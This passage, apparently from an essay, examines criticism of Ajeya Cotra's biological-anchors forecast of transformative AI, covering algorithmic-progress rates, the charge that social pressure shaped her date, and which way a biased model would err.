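In *Open Thread 422*, soon after the retrospective, Alexander quoted an objection from David Schneider-Joseph that he hadn't heard before. Cotra had estimated that human technology was about two and a half orders of magnitude worse than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, along with the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these had little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

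The final model uses a smaller penalty of one order of magnitude. Cotra describes this as an allowance for "how sophisticated our architectures seem to be as of 2020", so she did intend it to apply to that year. Alexander remembered that she had also compared AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, and those comparisons would depend on the date. Schneider-Joseph's objection therefore affects some of her evidence, but perhaps not all.

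The year matters more if algorithms improve quickly. Over twenty years, the requirement falls 256-fold if it halves every 2.5 years, but about a millionfold if it halves every year. An estimate that could apply equally to 2000 or 2020 could be badly wrong at the faster rate, and the objection doesn't show whether it would be too high or too low.

Nobody can measure the right value until a transformative model exists. For example, a language model that uses a trillion parameters for every word needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per word. At four words per subjective second, that is nearly 10¹³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Cotra's figure. Her estimate would look much too high if a model that small proved transformative, but good if developers had to make models a thousand times larger.

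### Whether she aimed for an acceptable date

One of Alexander's readers had a different explanation for the late date, which was that social pressure might have largely settled it in advance. On this view, if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date reasonable. The reader was accusing her of the kind of motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty.

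The main evidence was Cotra's 2022 move of her forecast to 2040. She had said the change came mostly from thinking and talking with people rather than from events, but it went in the same direction as opinion around her. The reader acknowledged that she had moved before ChatGPT caused the largest shift in opinion.

Alexander answered that looking into the details had made him doubt this explanation. The study she used was the only suitable one on algorithmic progress at the time, so she had little freedom to choose another rate. Even if she had adjusted its rate up instead of down, he said, the forecast would still have been far too late.

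The reader replied that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date without changing the input Alexander blamed.

Schneider-Joseph's comment weakens Alexander's answer too. The study Cotra relied on also reported halving times between 25 days and six months for other tasks, mostly harder ones that used newer kinds of network. Cotra could have used these faster figures, though they came from fewer years of progress and she had reasons to distrust narrow benchmarks.

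Cotra says she kept her argument somewhat conservative for sceptical reviewers, which partly fits the suggestion of social pressure. Another of Alexander's readers said that if she had used the correct rate in 2020, they would have disbelieved it and trusted the whole report less. An author who expects this reaction has a reason to choose cautious inputs, and doing so isn't deceptive if she discloses it.

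### Which way a biased model should err

If an expectation of early AI had biased Cotra's model, its errors should tend to push the forecast toward earlier dates. The largest error anyone has found pushes it toward later dates, which is weak evidence against the usual claim of bias.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model biased toward early dates still gives a late forecast 30% of the time, an unbiased model 50% of the time, and a model biased toward late dates 80% of the time. A reader who considered all three equally likely and then learned that the forecast was late should put their chances at 19%, 31% and 50%, respectively. A bias toward early dates becomes less likely but isn't ruled out. The inputs also don't provide several separate tests, because one surprise about algorithms accounts for most of the error.

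Readers may also have expected from the start that the model's date would be too late. Karnofsky argued, in an argument he reprinted in *Most Important Century*, that the model gives only an upper bound on the date. If he was right, the method should produce a date that turns out too late, whatever Cotra believed. Cotra, however, treated her date as a rough central estimate.

No one has established that Cotra's date was too late, either. By October 2026, no AI had met her definition of transformative. When a reader asked how Alexander could already count Davidson's 2043 forecast as a failure, Alexander admitted that this was a judgment call. If transformative AI arrives around 2050, Cotra will have been right about the date because another error, such as a training requirement that was too low, offset the error in her value for algorithms.

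That requirement depends on the weights she gave the anchors, and an author who expected early AI could have skewed those weights more easily than a published trend. Most of the inputs checked against events so far are ones that anyone could measure.
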